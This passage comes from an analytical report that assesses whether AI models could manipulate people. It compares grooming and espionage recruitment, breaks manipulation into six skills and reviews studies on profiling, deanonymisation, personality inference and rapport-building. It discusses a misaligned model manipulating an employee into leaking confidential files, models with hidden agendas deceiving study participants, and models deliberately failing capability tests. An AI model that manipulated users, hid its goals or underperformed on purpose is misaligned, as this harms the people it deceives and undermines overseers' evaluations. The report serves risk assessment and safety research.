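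The definition that Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic proposed includes all five stages. As Jeglic and colleagues quote it, an abuser "may" select a victim, gain access, develop trust and desensitise the child. On that reading, no single stage is required, but the definition doesn't establish which stages an offender can do without in practice.

### Adjusting to feedback

Elliott's own model explains how an offender decides what to do next, which a list of stages leaves out. He borrows the idea of a feedback loop from control theory, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and illustrates it with a thermostat. The thermostat compares a room's temperature with the desired one, turns on the heating if the room is too cold, and compares again. It has to keep checking because something like an open window can change the temperature.

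In Elliott's model, the offender compares the current situation with the one they want. If there is a gap, the offender can try a different approach, settle for less or give up. In the first phase, which Elliott calls potentiality, the offender creates favourable conditions by building rapport, offering incentives, lowering the other person's inhibitions and reducing the risk of discovery. In the second phase, disclosure, the offender gradually reveals what they want and watches the response. The other person has wishes of their own and may respond in ways the offender did not expect.

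This accounts for several things that a fixed sequence explains poorly. Winters and colleagues note in their validation study that an offender who meets resistance may go back to building trust, or may work on trust and desensitisation at the same time. This also explains why the process can take minutes in one case and years in another, since the time depends on how large the gap is and how much the risk of discovery grows as the process continues.

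Elliott built the model by combining three earlier ones, so it is a theory and needs separate evidence. The National Children's Advocacy Center summarises a systematic review of 12 studies of real online cases, which found that offenders' strategies were highly adaptive and tailored to the individual. This fits Elliott's model but doesn't test its particular loops, because a vaguer theory in which offenders improvise would predict much the same.

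If Elliott is broadly right, though, reproducing the typical behaviours of each stage would not be enough to groom someone. The offender also has to read the target's responses and know when to stop or turn back. The survivor scale counts behaviours, so it is of little use for judging that ability.

### Skipped stages and fast online cases

The most direct objection to any stage model is that offenders skip stages. A parent, for example, does not need to gain access to their own child. *Research + Reform*, a review by the Australian child protection organisation Bravehearts, describes a 2018 study by Plummer that divided grooming into two stages. Most survivors of abuse outside the family had experienced both stages, but only the second was relevant for those abused within the family.

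Winters and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether every offender goes through all five stages, or always in the same order, and their model doesn't assume that an offender works on only one stage at a time. This makes the model more believable but harder to refute, since a missing stage or an unusual order doesn't count against it. It works better as a list of problems an offender may have to solve than as a fixed sequence, though circumstances may already have removed some of those problems.

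Online cases follow a different order and sometimes move much faster. *Parental Responses to Online Sexual Grooming Events Experienced by Their Teenage Children* describes five stages in which the offender begins to build a relationship while still choosing a victim, then checks how much the parents know before making the relationship secret and exclusive. The Sexual Grooming Model has no separate stage for this risk assessment. The online sequence is not firmly established, however. The scoping review *Victims of Technology-Assisted Child Sexual Abuse* reports that other studies only partly matched a linear process that one study had described.

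The National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography includes an analysis of 50 online conversations between offenders and adults posing as adolescents. The analysis also supported an established stage model, but decoys have reasons to keep talking that real teenagers don't, so these conversations are better evidence of what offenders try than of what works.

*Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US* reports a survey of 2,639 people, of whom 22.5% had encountered online sexual solicitation in childhood. In 74.8% of those episodes, the contact was so brief that the child learned little about the other person. This doesn't show that grooming is usually quick, because the survey counted grooming by adults separately, and many solicitations presumably led nowhere. In practice, it is difficult to separate grooming from one-off solicitation. *Why They Speak Up (or Don’t)*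 reports an online grooming rate of 44.1% among adolescents, but a single incident was enough to count, and the researchers question whether they included some one-off harassment. They also point out that 83.3% had experienced more than one of the situations in the questionnaire.

An offender who contacts many children briefly doesn't need to build much trust or be very patient, as long as a few respond. Success of this kind, like that of Russia's recruiters on Telegram, is little evidence that someone could win over a particular reluctant person.

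### Grooming and recruitment compared

Elliott wanted his model to cover more than sexual abuse, and he mentions terrorism and trafficking as other settings. He defines grooming by its unlawful or exploitative goal and the need for another person's compliance. Espionage recruitment also fits that definition, and it has much in common with grooming for sexual abuse.

| What the manipulator does | Espionage recruitment | Child sexual grooming |
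|---|---|---|
| Selects | Looks for access to secrets, then for motive and suitability | Looks for vulnerability and opportunity |
| Builds trust | Becomes the source's friend and confidant | Wins over the child, and often the adults responsible |
| Escalates | Moves from minor documents to secrets | Moves from ordinary contact to abuse |
| Keeps it secret | Teaches the source to avoid detection | Discourages the child from telling anyone |
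| Maintains it | Gives tasks, support and pay, and may hand the source to another officer | Tries to continue the abuse and preserve the child's silence |

The steps of child grooming and espionage recruitment achieve similar things, which can make the two processes look more alike than they are. A child depends on adults for care and permission and has usually learned to obey them, so an offender who is a parent, teacher or coach starts with authority that a case officer has to earn. Untrained people can succeed at grooming partly because of their position, so their success is weak evidence that the same steps would be easy with an adult employee.

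The processes also differ because an adult source, unlike a child, can consent. Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic object even to definitions that refer to a child's "compliance", because the word suggests voluntary participation and may shift blame to the victim. Gifts to a child are therefore not equivalent to a source's pay, though both can help sustain the relationship. The fake consultancies are an intermediate case because their recruits are adults who accept payment but may never learn whom they are working for.

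The closest parallel in the grooming literature to the employee with the confidential files may be the parent whose trust the offender wins. That parent is an independent adult, is not paid to betray anyone, and would end the relationship at once if they knew its purpose. The evidence is thinnest for parents, because the survivor scale relies on what people remember from childhood, and much of what the offender did to win over the parents would have happened when the child wasn't there.

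## From stages to a list of skills

The CIA teaches its case officers the stages of recruitment, but Burkett thinks it has a poorer grasp of what makes someone good at them. Colleagues call successful officers "natural recruiters", and because trainers believe the talent is inborn, they miss chances to develop it in others. A list of stages leaves an assessor with a similar problem, because it gives the order of events between two people rather than the skills a model would need.

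One stage usually calls for several skills. During development, a case officer has to get on with the person, keep revising the first impression of their motives, make a small request and decide from the response whether to go further. The same skill can also be needed in several stages. Burkett writes that liking matters throughout the cycle, and a source who stops trusting the case officer after five years may well end the relationship.

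Confusing stages with skills leads to mistakes. A model might fail at the development stage only because it makes its first request too early. A developer who reported this as an inability to build rapport would be wrong, and the model might pass the stage with just a slower timetable.

### Six skills

Six skills cover most of what recruitment and grooming require:

- target selection, or finding people who have what the manipulator wants and might give it;
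- assessment, or learning a chosen person's motives, needs and likely response;
- rapport, the felt closeness and trust between two people, kept up over time;
- incremental commitment, or moving a person from small requests to large ones, each made easier by the last;
- stage judgement, or deciding when to advance, wait, go back or give up with a particular person;
- handling, or directing a person who has agreed, which includes giving tasks, keeping the relationship private, answering doubts, sustaining motivation and ending the relationship.

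How to divide the skills is partly a matter of choice. The list separates two abilities if someone could plausibly have one without the other. Handling clearly meets this test, since Ames was poor at developing sources but good at handling existing ones. The same seems to have been true of his employer, the CIA. Reuel Marc Gerecht writes in a chapter for the Hoover Press that the agency's operations directorate did badly throughout the Cold War at recruiting sources inside its hardest targets, but had some success in handling volunteers from those targets.

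The case for separating stage judgement from assessment is weaker, because someone who reads people well will often know when to stop. The list separates them because a model could accurately describe a person's reluctance and still press on, for instance if its training rewarded finishing tasks.

A CIA job notice for case officers provides a rough outside check on the list of six skills. The requirements include rapport and trust, sound judgement, and the ability to assess character and motivation, which correspond to three of the skills. The listed duties include two more, spotting and handling. Only incremental commitment has no obvious counterpart, perhaps because it is less attractive to advertise.

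The table shows which grooming stage in Winters and colleagues each skill comes from. It also shows what a researcher could observe if a model had the skill, and what might make the skill unnecessary.

| Skill | Recruitment stages | Grooming stages | Depends on | Observable success | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Spotting | Victim selection | No earlier skill | The people chosen have the wanted access more often than people picked at random | Volunteers; contacting everyone; a human who supplies a name |
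| Assessment | Assessing, developing | Victim selection, trust development | Target selection | Predictions about this person's reactions are better than predictions about an average person | A trial task; trying many people and keeping those who respond |
| Rapport | Developing to handover | Trust development, maintenance | Assessment, in part | The person reports trust and still chooses to talk weeks later | Pay; authority; an existing relationship |
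| Incremental commitment | Developing, recruiting | Desensitisation | Assessment, and rapport or a substitute for it | More people agree to a large request after smaller ones than when asked directly | A person who is already willing; a request whose importance the person doesn't see |
| Stage judgement | Developing onwards | All five | Assessment | Decisions to advance, wait or stop work better than a fixed timetable | A fixed timetable tried on many people; a human who decides |
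| Handling | Training and handling, handover or ending | Access and isolation, maintenance | An adult's agreement, however obtained | The person keeps carrying out tasks and keeps them private | A human who takes over; a harm that needs only one act |

Volunteers are a strong substitute for target selection, at least for an intelligence service. Gerecht reports that, according to former officers of the CIA's Soviet and East European division, all the important Soviet sources of the Cold War had volunteered. A fixed timetable is a much weaker substitute for stage judgement if the target is one named person, because one badly timed request may end the attempt.

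Handling is the most awkward category. A groomer usually needs time alone with a child before building trust, whereas a case officer teaches secrecy mainly after the source has agreed to spy. Isolation and secrecy share a row because both hide the relationship from other people. Grouping them doesn't imply that a child agrees to anything.

An AI assistant at work may need no skill to get private access, since employees already talk with it one to one. The employer may log those conversations, but logging is a safeguard, so it belongs in a control argument.

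### Which skills depend on others

The skills in the table depend on each other, but not in a fixed order. Rapport and assessment improve each other, because people reveal more to someone they like, and knowing a person's interests makes it easier to get on with them. A model that started with a poor assessment could therefore improve it by talking with the person for long enough.

A skill can also depend on an earlier result that the manipulator did not produce. The KGB and then its Russian successor handled Ames for a total of nine years, though neither had found or developed him. So a developer who shows that a model cannot persuade anyone to start leaking has shown nothing about how well it would direct someone who had already started.

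The earlier formula for a chain of steps uses each step's chance of success given that the previous steps succeeded. For the later skills, an experiment that measures incremental commitment among people new to the model could underestimate that chance, because the employee in the claim might have relied on the assistant for two months before it asked for anything. It would be fairer to test people who have already used the model for some time.

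### Abilities a machine needs

Dassanayake and colleagues start instead from what a machine would need. Their indirect inability argument rests on an initial list of three prerequisites. Situational awareness is a system's understanding of itself and its surroundings, such as which employees have which privileges. Strategic planning is the ability to make a plan, adapt it after setbacks and pursue it over many interactions. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel, and to predict what they will do as a result.

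Dassanayake's group pairs each prerequisite with existing tests, including the Situational Awareness Dataset, a simulated auction and a theory-of-mind benchmark called ToMBench. Scores below a set threshold on all three would support the inability claim. In 2025 the group judged that frontier models had only basic self-knowledge, struggled with long-term planning and often misread complicated beliefs. An assessor can't apply that judgement to a current model and would have to run the tests again. The group also wants the thresholds to leave a margin for any abilities that tools or further training might add after deployment.

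This approach catches problems that would be missed by studying only human cases. Unlike a case officer, a model may have to work out whether a relationship is real or a test, and continue a plan through several copies of itself that share no memory. Even a charming model could fail to sustain rapport if it forgets each conversation when the next one begins, though a developer could remove that obstacle by giving it a memory.

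However, the three prerequisites leave out rapport. Someone can predict another person's feelings accurately without being able to build rapport with them. Dassanayake and colleagues also note that a model with good theory of mind and poor planning might still manipulate people in short interactions.

The prerequisites apply better to a misaligned system acting alone than to a model used by a criminal, who can make the plan, explain the target company to the model and decide when to proceed. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, describes a similar division of labour among dishonest sources who invent intelligence for money. Few people are clever enough and good enough at storytelling to keep up a false identity under regular questioning, but Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, expects AI to make this easier. An assessor worried about misuse should therefore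 rate the skills of the person and the model together.

### Tests of rapport and deception

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models more directly, with tasks in which the models talked to human participants. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on the open model of that name, describes four such tasks and gives the model's results.

- In Charm Offensive, the participant and the model role-played two friends catching up after a long time. Afterwards, 80% of participants reported a personal connection with the chatbot and 65% found it trustworthy.
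- In Hidden Agenda, participants believed that the chatbot was there to help them learn, but the model had a secret goal. It got 34% to click a suspicious link, 9% to find a researcher's email address and 11% to run disguised code.
- In Money Talks, the model tried to persuade participants to give part of a £20 bonus to charity. It did no better than asking them without any conversation.
- In Web of Lies, the model argued for either the right or the wrong answer to a simple factual question. Human persuaders shifted belief towards the wrong answer by 23%, while Gemma 2 had no detectable effect.

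These results are out of date. Newer models have beaten expert debaters and persuaded people to sign real petitions, so Gemma 2's weakness at lying is no evidence that a current model is weak at it. At the time, the Gemma team already suspected that people clicked the link partly because they trusted the research platform.

The tasks still divide the problem usefully because they test lying separately. A list based on stages tends to leave lying out because manipulators may lie at every stage, and the six skills leave it out too. Deception could be a seventh skill, but a hidden goal is already part of the definition of sustained manipulation, so it is simpler to make concealment a condition of success for all six. For example, a model has not shown rapport if the person realizes the friendship is fake.

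Researchers can also measure concealment by testing how well others detect it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) uses transcripts from Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies to study whether people and AI systems working together detect deception better than either does alone.

The results also show why a good score on one skill shouldn't substitute for testing another. Most participants liked talking to Gemma 2, yet it raised no more money than a bare request did. Predicting donations from the rapport scores would have given the wrong answer, but because these were separate tasks, this doesn't prove that rapport is useless for getting people to act.

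The four tasks don't cover what happens between conversations. None of them required the model to wait, win back someone who had lost interest, or direct a person over several weeks, so they barely test stage judgement or handling.

### AI in the recruitment cycle

*The Digital Case Officer* (2025) is the closest published attempt to match AI to the stages of recruitment. It comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that wants US intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The paper assigns AI a part in every stage. AI would search large amounts of data for people with access, profile their motives, talk with them through an invented persona, and later advise recruited sources on security and watch them for signs of stress.

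SCSP expects AI to manage hundreds of trust-building conversations at once, which no human officer could, and to keep one going for months until the person trusts the AI. It also describes an AI that could plan and carry out a recruitment with little human input. But elsewhere it writes that building the trust needed to make someone betray their country is a process "that an algorithm cannot perform", and it concludes that deep personal trust will always require a human.

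Part of the conflict disappears if SCSP means two kinds of trust. Someone might trust an online acquaintance enough to keep chatting about work, but not enough to risk prison. This reading fits the paper's opening story, itself written by a language model, in which an AI system talks with a foreign researcher for about a week before a human officer takes over. It also fits SCSP's proposal that machines do the early work on many people while officers concentrate on the most valuable ones.

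But SCSP doesn't keep to that distinction. It warns that a source who learns they risked their life because of conversations with a machine may feel betrayed and stop cooperating. That source must have trusted the machine enough to take the risk. Some passages about human involvement also concern responsibility rather than ability. SCSP wants a person to approve each recruitment because somebody must answer for it, which would be a good reason even if the AI were the better recruiter.

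Neither claim is based on a test. SCSP held workshops from early 2025 with intelligence officials, former officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry, and added research from open sources. To support the idea that trust is distinctively human, it quotes a 2023 speech by Richard Moore, then the head of MI6. The participants' experience is useful evidence, particularly about what sources need from a case officer. But they had far less experience of AI systems trying to do the same job, so neither developers nor critics can cite SCSP as evidence of whether models have the skill.

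Mulligan, writing before SCSP's paper came out, also says that AI will change how officers spot, assess, develop, recruit and handle sources. He notes that researchers have paid much less attention to this than to AI in intelligence analysis. He writes mainly about what intelligence services ought to do, and makes few claims about what they are doing now.

Mulligan also sketches an argument that AI persuasion might be limited. People might always be able to recognise machine-written language and might come to resent it, which would make a persuasive message from an AI less convincing than one from a human. He rejects the argument because he doubts that machine language will stay recognisable. But the employee with the files already knows that the assistant is an AI, so the question in that case is whether people will resent or distrust a system that they have found useful every day for months.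 SCSP's mapping doesn't help much with that question either, since its digital case officers mostly pretend to be human.

### An evidence scale

The skills need ratings that separate strong evidence from plausible speculation. The scale has four levels.

- Shown in controlled trials with people. Researchers compared people who dealt with a model with a suitable comparison group, and measured an outcome that represents the skill.
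- Seen in real use. Reliable records show a model exercising the skill outside an experiment, though usually without a comparison group and often with a human directing it.
- Shown only in part or by proxy. The evidence covers one component of the skill, or a stand-in such as a simulated user, a role-play or a written test.
- No direct evidence. No available study or documented case shows a model exercising the skill.

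The levels don't form a strict ranking. A trial gives better evidence that the model caused the effect, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically cause participants real harm, so a trial has to use a mild substitute. Real cases involve real harm, but it can be hard to tell how much the model contributed. For example, the fake consultancies that the FBI shut down used AI-generated photographs, but the photographs don't show whether a model could have won over the applicants.

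Proxy evidence is the easiest kind to collect and to overrate. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models in conversations where GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, plays the human user and also serves as the judge. This can show which models write manipulative messages, but Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view. A simulated user may give in when a person would not, or resist when a person would give in. The judge may miss these differences if it has the same blind spots as the simulated user.

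Using human participants doesn't automatically put a study in the top category. Charm Offensive involved real people, but they acted out a friendship in a single conversation, which is still a proxy for rapport kept up over time.

"No direct evidence" describes the state of research, and doesn't mean that a model cannot do something. How much an absence of findings should reassure an assessor depends on how likely the existing studies were to reveal the skill. Suppose the assessor starts out thinking it equally likely that the model has the skill or lacks it. Let d be the chance that the studies would have detected the skill if the model had it, and assume that they never detect a skill that isn't there. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has the skill is

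(1 − d) / (2 − d)

If nobody has looked, d is 0 and the chance is still 50%. If studies had a 30% chance of detecting the skill, d is 0.3 and the chance falls only to about 41%. If d is 0.9, which would take a thorough set of tests, the chance falls to about 9%.

For several of the skills, d is probably low. The studies would be long and expensive, the most realistic versions would be unethical, and an intelligence service that had succeeded would have little reason to publish. Dassanayake and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet tested a model's ability to manipulate people for a misaligned goal, such as obtaining sensitive data.

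The assessor should record failed tests separately, because the scale grades only evidence that a model has a skill. Dassanayake's group describes how adding increasing amounts of random noise to a model's parameters can help show whether it failed deliberately. A model that lacks the skill should get steadily worse, while one that is holding back often improves at first, because the noise disrupts the holding back before it damages the skill.

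## Choosing and assessing a person

A manipulator who wants confidential files has to find out who has access to them, learn what those people are like, and guess who might hand the files over. Target selection and assessment depend on these three abilities, which researchers have tested very unevenly. Language models are good at collecting facts about people and fair at judging personality. Nobody seems to have publicly tested whether a model can predict that someone would agree to betray an employer.

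### Finding who has access

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, got permission from 30 computer scientists to build profiles of them from public information. They gave an AI system only each person's name and main affiliation. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the system found an average of 96 facts per person, of which 93% (about 89) were correct. Human experts found 15, all correct.

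That version took 21 minutes per person, while the experts took 18. A version running on GPT-4o took five minutes and found 70 facts, but refused to profile 30% of the people. The bigger advantage is cost, which Chen and colleagues put at under $3 per person.

The test used academics because they leave a lot of reliable information online, so the result is probably close to the upper limit. People who handle secrets may publish much less about themselves. The test also started with a named person, so it didn't cover picking a target out of a crowd. Even a long list of facts about someone may not reveal which files they can open.

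In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the identifying details, and asked AI agents with web access to identify each person. The agents named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their accounts are easier to identify than most. In a harder test on partly redacted interviews with scientists, the agents seem to have identified 9 of 33 people, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

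This matters for target selection because people may complain about an employer more freely under a pseudonym. But a skilled investigator could do everything the models did. Lermen and colleagues think the models relied on the same clues an investigator would use and mainly made the work cheaper.

### Real use, and warnings about it

Intelligence Online's *Comment l'IA peut aider le renseignement européen à recruter des taupes* (2026) reported on 12 October that several European intelligence services were testing an AI tool on data from Bauman University in Moscow, which the article describes as Russian military intelligence's school. The tool could help them pick out possible recruits inside Moscow's services. Of the reported cases, this is the closest to target selection for espionage. But the trial was still in progress, so it doesn't show that the tool chooses better than an analyst would,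 and the tool may not be a language model.

The evidence from AI companies is more detailed but concerns other crimes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently working for the Russian state, that used AI to gather public information and build target lists for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up access to their accounts). Its planning and attacks covered more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. People still set the targets across the cyber operations in the report. A target list for phishing also doesn't need to be as good as one for recruitment, because the victim only has to make a mistake.

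Anthropic also mentions surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. Antipov (2026) writes in *Один человек вместо разведотдела. ИИ резко удешевляет государственную слежку*, an article in the Russian security press, that Anthropic's model Claude already helps authorities turn huge datasets into ready-made lists of targets. Those lists show that a model can help sort people, but the authorities were not looking for people who would cooperate.

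Two other accounts give warnings that may be right, but neither documents a case of AI being used in recruitment. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies' AI tools can "likely" identify targets and map relationships, and that the agencies use them almost entirely in secret. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект спростив шпигунство за керівниками технологічних компаній* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article, warns that AI can compile a dossier on a technology executive or engineer almost instantly. It adds that psychological attachment remains the main source of influence.

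On the evidence scale, finding and listing people counts as seen in real use, with humans directing the work. The evidence for recruitment in particular is only partial. Even so, a developer would struggle to argue that a current model with web access could not do it, because the older models used in the available tests already did well.

### Inferring traits and circumstances

An AI assistant may not need the web to learn about its users, because they tell it about themselves. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information.

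Zaman and Garimella then removed the messages in which people openly described themselves, and had an open model infer their country, gender and age bracket from the rest. The model's F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. F1 penalises both wrong answers and missed cases, and a perfect score is 1. The first 5% of a person's history already contained most of the signal for country and gender.

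The errors followed stereotypes. The model took half of the women for men, partly because it associated technical subjects with men, and it did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found a similar weakness in six leading models. They misjudged an author's age in a case chosen to run against stereotype, and their confidence did not match their accuracy. A manipulator who relied on such guesses could badly misread an unusual person. But an assistant in an office would also have the messages that Zaman and Garimella removed, and could ask the person directly.

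Some results look more impressive than they are. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that, in the most extreme case, a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from a single conversation. In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), 14 people gave a system's inferences about them from their social media an average rating of 4.73 out of 5. People readily accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves, so the rating is weaker evidence than the system's F1 score of 0.97 for extracting stated facts. Even at extraction, the system did worst on the person with the most material.

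Direct comparisons with humans are rare. In *IP-Dialog* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred users' attributes from dialogues more accurately than human annotators. However, the dialogues were synthetic, and invented users may fit a model's stereotypes better than real people do.

Personality is harder to infer than nationality. Most studies use the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They compare a model's ratings with people's own answers to a questionnaire and report a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An early study, *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023), found an average correlation of 0.29 when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated people from their Facebook posts.

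Later studies with untrained models did little better at first. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) also used Facebook posts, while *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews about people's lives. Results improved in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model on some of the same interviews. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) studied psychological problems, such as anxiety and impulsiveness, instead of ordinary traits.

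| Study | People | What the models read | Correlation with self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marengo and colleagues | 1,214 | Two years of Facebook posts | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| Zhu and colleagues, without training | 518 | Interviews | At most 0.27 |
| Zhu and colleagues, with training | 518, about a fifth of them for testing | The same interviews | Up to 0.72 |
| Ringwald and colleagues | 108 | About 15 one-minute diaries each | 0.32 to 0.61 |

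A correlation of 0.3 is not much use for judging one person. If scores follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation is right about 60% of the time when it rates someone as more agreeable than average, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At 0.72 it is right about 76% of the time. Some of the error comes from the questionnaires, since both the Facebook study and the interview studies used short forms with two questions per trait. But the two models' ratings in the Facebook study matched each other far more than they matched people's questionnaire scores, so a similar rating from a second model is weak evidence that the first is right.

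The trained model's result matters most for an inability argument, because Clymer's group wants a model to fail even after extra training. A developer who reported only untrained models' weak scores would have missed this. The high figure still needs some caution because it comes from the better of two training runs and from one trait, conscientiousness. Results for extraversion varied between runs. The interviews came from five groups, including firefighters and people with multiple sclerosis, and the groups answered different questions, so a trained model might partly learn to recognise the group and guess its typical personality.

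Untrained models can also do better with the right material. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), seven commercial models rated people from video diaries or recordings of whatever was on their minds. The models' ratings matched self-reports about as well as, or better than, ratings by other people usually do. The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* presents this as AI knowing people as well as those closest to them, or even better. The same page later notes that the study, which covered more than 160 people, did not test the models against friends or family. It compared them with figures from earlier research, which is reasonable but less direct than the headline suggests.

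Ordinary chats more closely match the case of the employee with the files. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users for *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*. They trained a small language model to sort people into three levels on each personality trait, and in several cases it beat chance. It did especially well on extraversion when people discussed relationships or reflected on themselves, with accuracy 44% above the baseline. Desmarais (2026), covering the study for Euronews, gives the top accuracy as 60%. The classifier was far less capable than the models behind current chatbots, so these results more likely understate than overstate what a large model could infer.

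None of these studies measures quite what a case officer wants to know. Burkett's officers look for motives, such as where a person feels undervalued, and people with the same trait can have different motives. A conscientious employee, for example, may be loyal to the firm or furious at its carelessness. The diary study comes closer because it tracks distress from day to day, though the daily correlations averaged only 0.28. Trait inference has therefore been only partly demonstrated. Its accuracy was measured on real people, but it is one component of assessment, and nobody has shown that these ratings make a manipulator more effective.

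### Predicting who would agree

There is no direct evidence that a model can predict whether a person would agree to leak files. Wright and colleagues found that the models' ratings predicted some daily behaviour, but everyday behaviour is very different from betraying an employer. *IP-Dialog* includes prediction and decision tasks in which GPT-4o scored 82 and human annotators 69, but this is even weaker evidence because the users are invented.

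Such a test would be hard to build. Few people agree to spy, the services that recruit them keep the records secret, and nobody learns what people who were never approached would have said. Willingness also changes with who asks, what they ask for, and what has happened between the two people by then, so a model couldn't infer it from a profile alone.

Even with a good test, most of the people it flagged would refuse, because willing people are so rare. Let b be the share of people who would agree, s the share of those people the test catches, and f the share of everyone else it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person would really agree is

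s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 person in 10,000 would agree to be recruited, and that a test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among a million people, the test would flag 90 of the 100 who would agree and 49,995 who would refuse. Only about 0.2% of the people flagged would agree. To raise that to half, the test could wrongly flag no more than about 9 in every 100,000 people who would refuse.

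Some searches can work even when their targets are rare. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only 1 account in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find 9% of those matches, and 90% of the matches it named would be correct. To do that, it would have to name a wrong person for only about one in a million of the accounts without a match. They tested just 5,000 such accounts, too few to measure an error rate that low, so the estimate is uncertain. It is still believable because identities can be checked against evidence. An employer, a home town and an unusual hobby may together fit only one person, whereas no comparable set of facts establishes that someone would betray a colleague.

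Human officers have the same problem. In 1985 Aldrich Ames was getting divorced and was in debt, but so were many people who never sold a secret. Officers deal with this by collecting more evidence, which is part of what the development stage is for. In the invented example, a second, equally accurate test would raise the chance that a person flagged every time would agree to about 3%, a third to 37% and a fourth to 91%. The four tests together would still catch 66% of the willing. This assumes that the tests are independent, which real signs seldom are, since someone who complains about the boss on Monday will probably complain on Tuesday too. But the calculation shows why months of contact can identify a willing person when a profile can't, and a model that talks with someone every day has that much contact.

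A developer can fairly say that no model has shown it can pick out a future leaker. But this is weak evidence that a model could not manipulate an employee, because human recruiters can't reliably pick out future leakers either and still recruit people.

### When willing people identify themselves

A manipulator who can easily contact many people doesn't have to predict who would agree. Nearly everyone the test flags in the example would refuse, but the share of willing people is 18 times higher in the flagged group than in the population. A case officer could not get to know 50,000 people, but a model might be able to talk with all of them and see who responds. The Five Eyes bulletin describes a slower version already in use, in which recruiters advertise for analysts and wait for applications. More than half of the American spies in Herbig's data volunteered, so some willing people will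 come forward without persuasion.

An assistant that talks with its users every day has even less need to search. Employees who ask for help with a report may reveal which files they can open, and those who ask for advice about a difficult manager or an overdue loan reveal much of what a recruiter would want to know. In Zaman and Garimella's data, the median user had disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history. This habit of disclosure is well documented, but there is no published case of a model finding a willing recruit this way, so what a manipulator could do with the disclosures is still a plausible guess.

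Self-selection stops working when only a few people have the necessary access. If five administrators can open the files, and 1 person in 10,000 would agree, the chance that any of the five is willing is about 1 in 2,000. The manipulator then has to change someone's mind. The assistant may also never talk with the administrators, because they use a different tool or none at all.

Contacting everyone carries its own risk, since each person who refuses might report the conversation, and one report could lead the employer to check all the other conversations. A case officer who approaches one person at a time runs much less of this risk. How much the risk of being reported protects a company depends on whether employees would recognise an approach as suspicious, and a casual question from a familiar assistant may not seem suspicious.

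An assessor should therefore ask the developer how many people hold the access before giving much weight to poor target selection. If the claim concerns only a few people, such as the five administrators, the developer can reasonably set self-selection aside but still has to show that the model could not win over any of them.

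## Building and keeping trust

If only five administrators can open the files and none of them is willing, the manipulator has to win one of them over, which normally takes rapport. People tend to feel rapport with someone who pays attention to them, confides in them as well as asking questions, keeps promises, and seems like the same person from week to week. A language model has to build that rapport through text and, in an office, with someone who knows it is an AI.

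### How researchers measure rapport

Most studies ask people how they feel about a partner. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had people rate statements from three published scales, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered emotional trust, such as whether the person could confide in the partner, as well as reliability, felt connection and trust in online conversation. Separate scales measure disclosure. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) asked users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai about the intent, amount, depth, sentiment and honesty of what they told their AI.

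These scales are weak evidence of trust when something is at stake. For the reliability statements, people rate whether their partner would keep a promise or turn up to a meeting, but a week of texting gives a partner few chances to do either. Behaviour would be better evidence, though it is hard to measure well. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had people play a game in which they could transfer real money to their partner. Almost half (47.4%) transferred the maximum, which left too little variation to compare partners, so the researchers dropped the measure.

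### A week of texting with a hidden AI

The experiment closest to sustained manipulation comes from Gressel's team, whose paper also includes interviews with people who worked in romance scams. Participants texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed they were helping with a study of how people form relationships online and that both partners were human, but one was an AI. Both partners tried to build trust through platonic conversation, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

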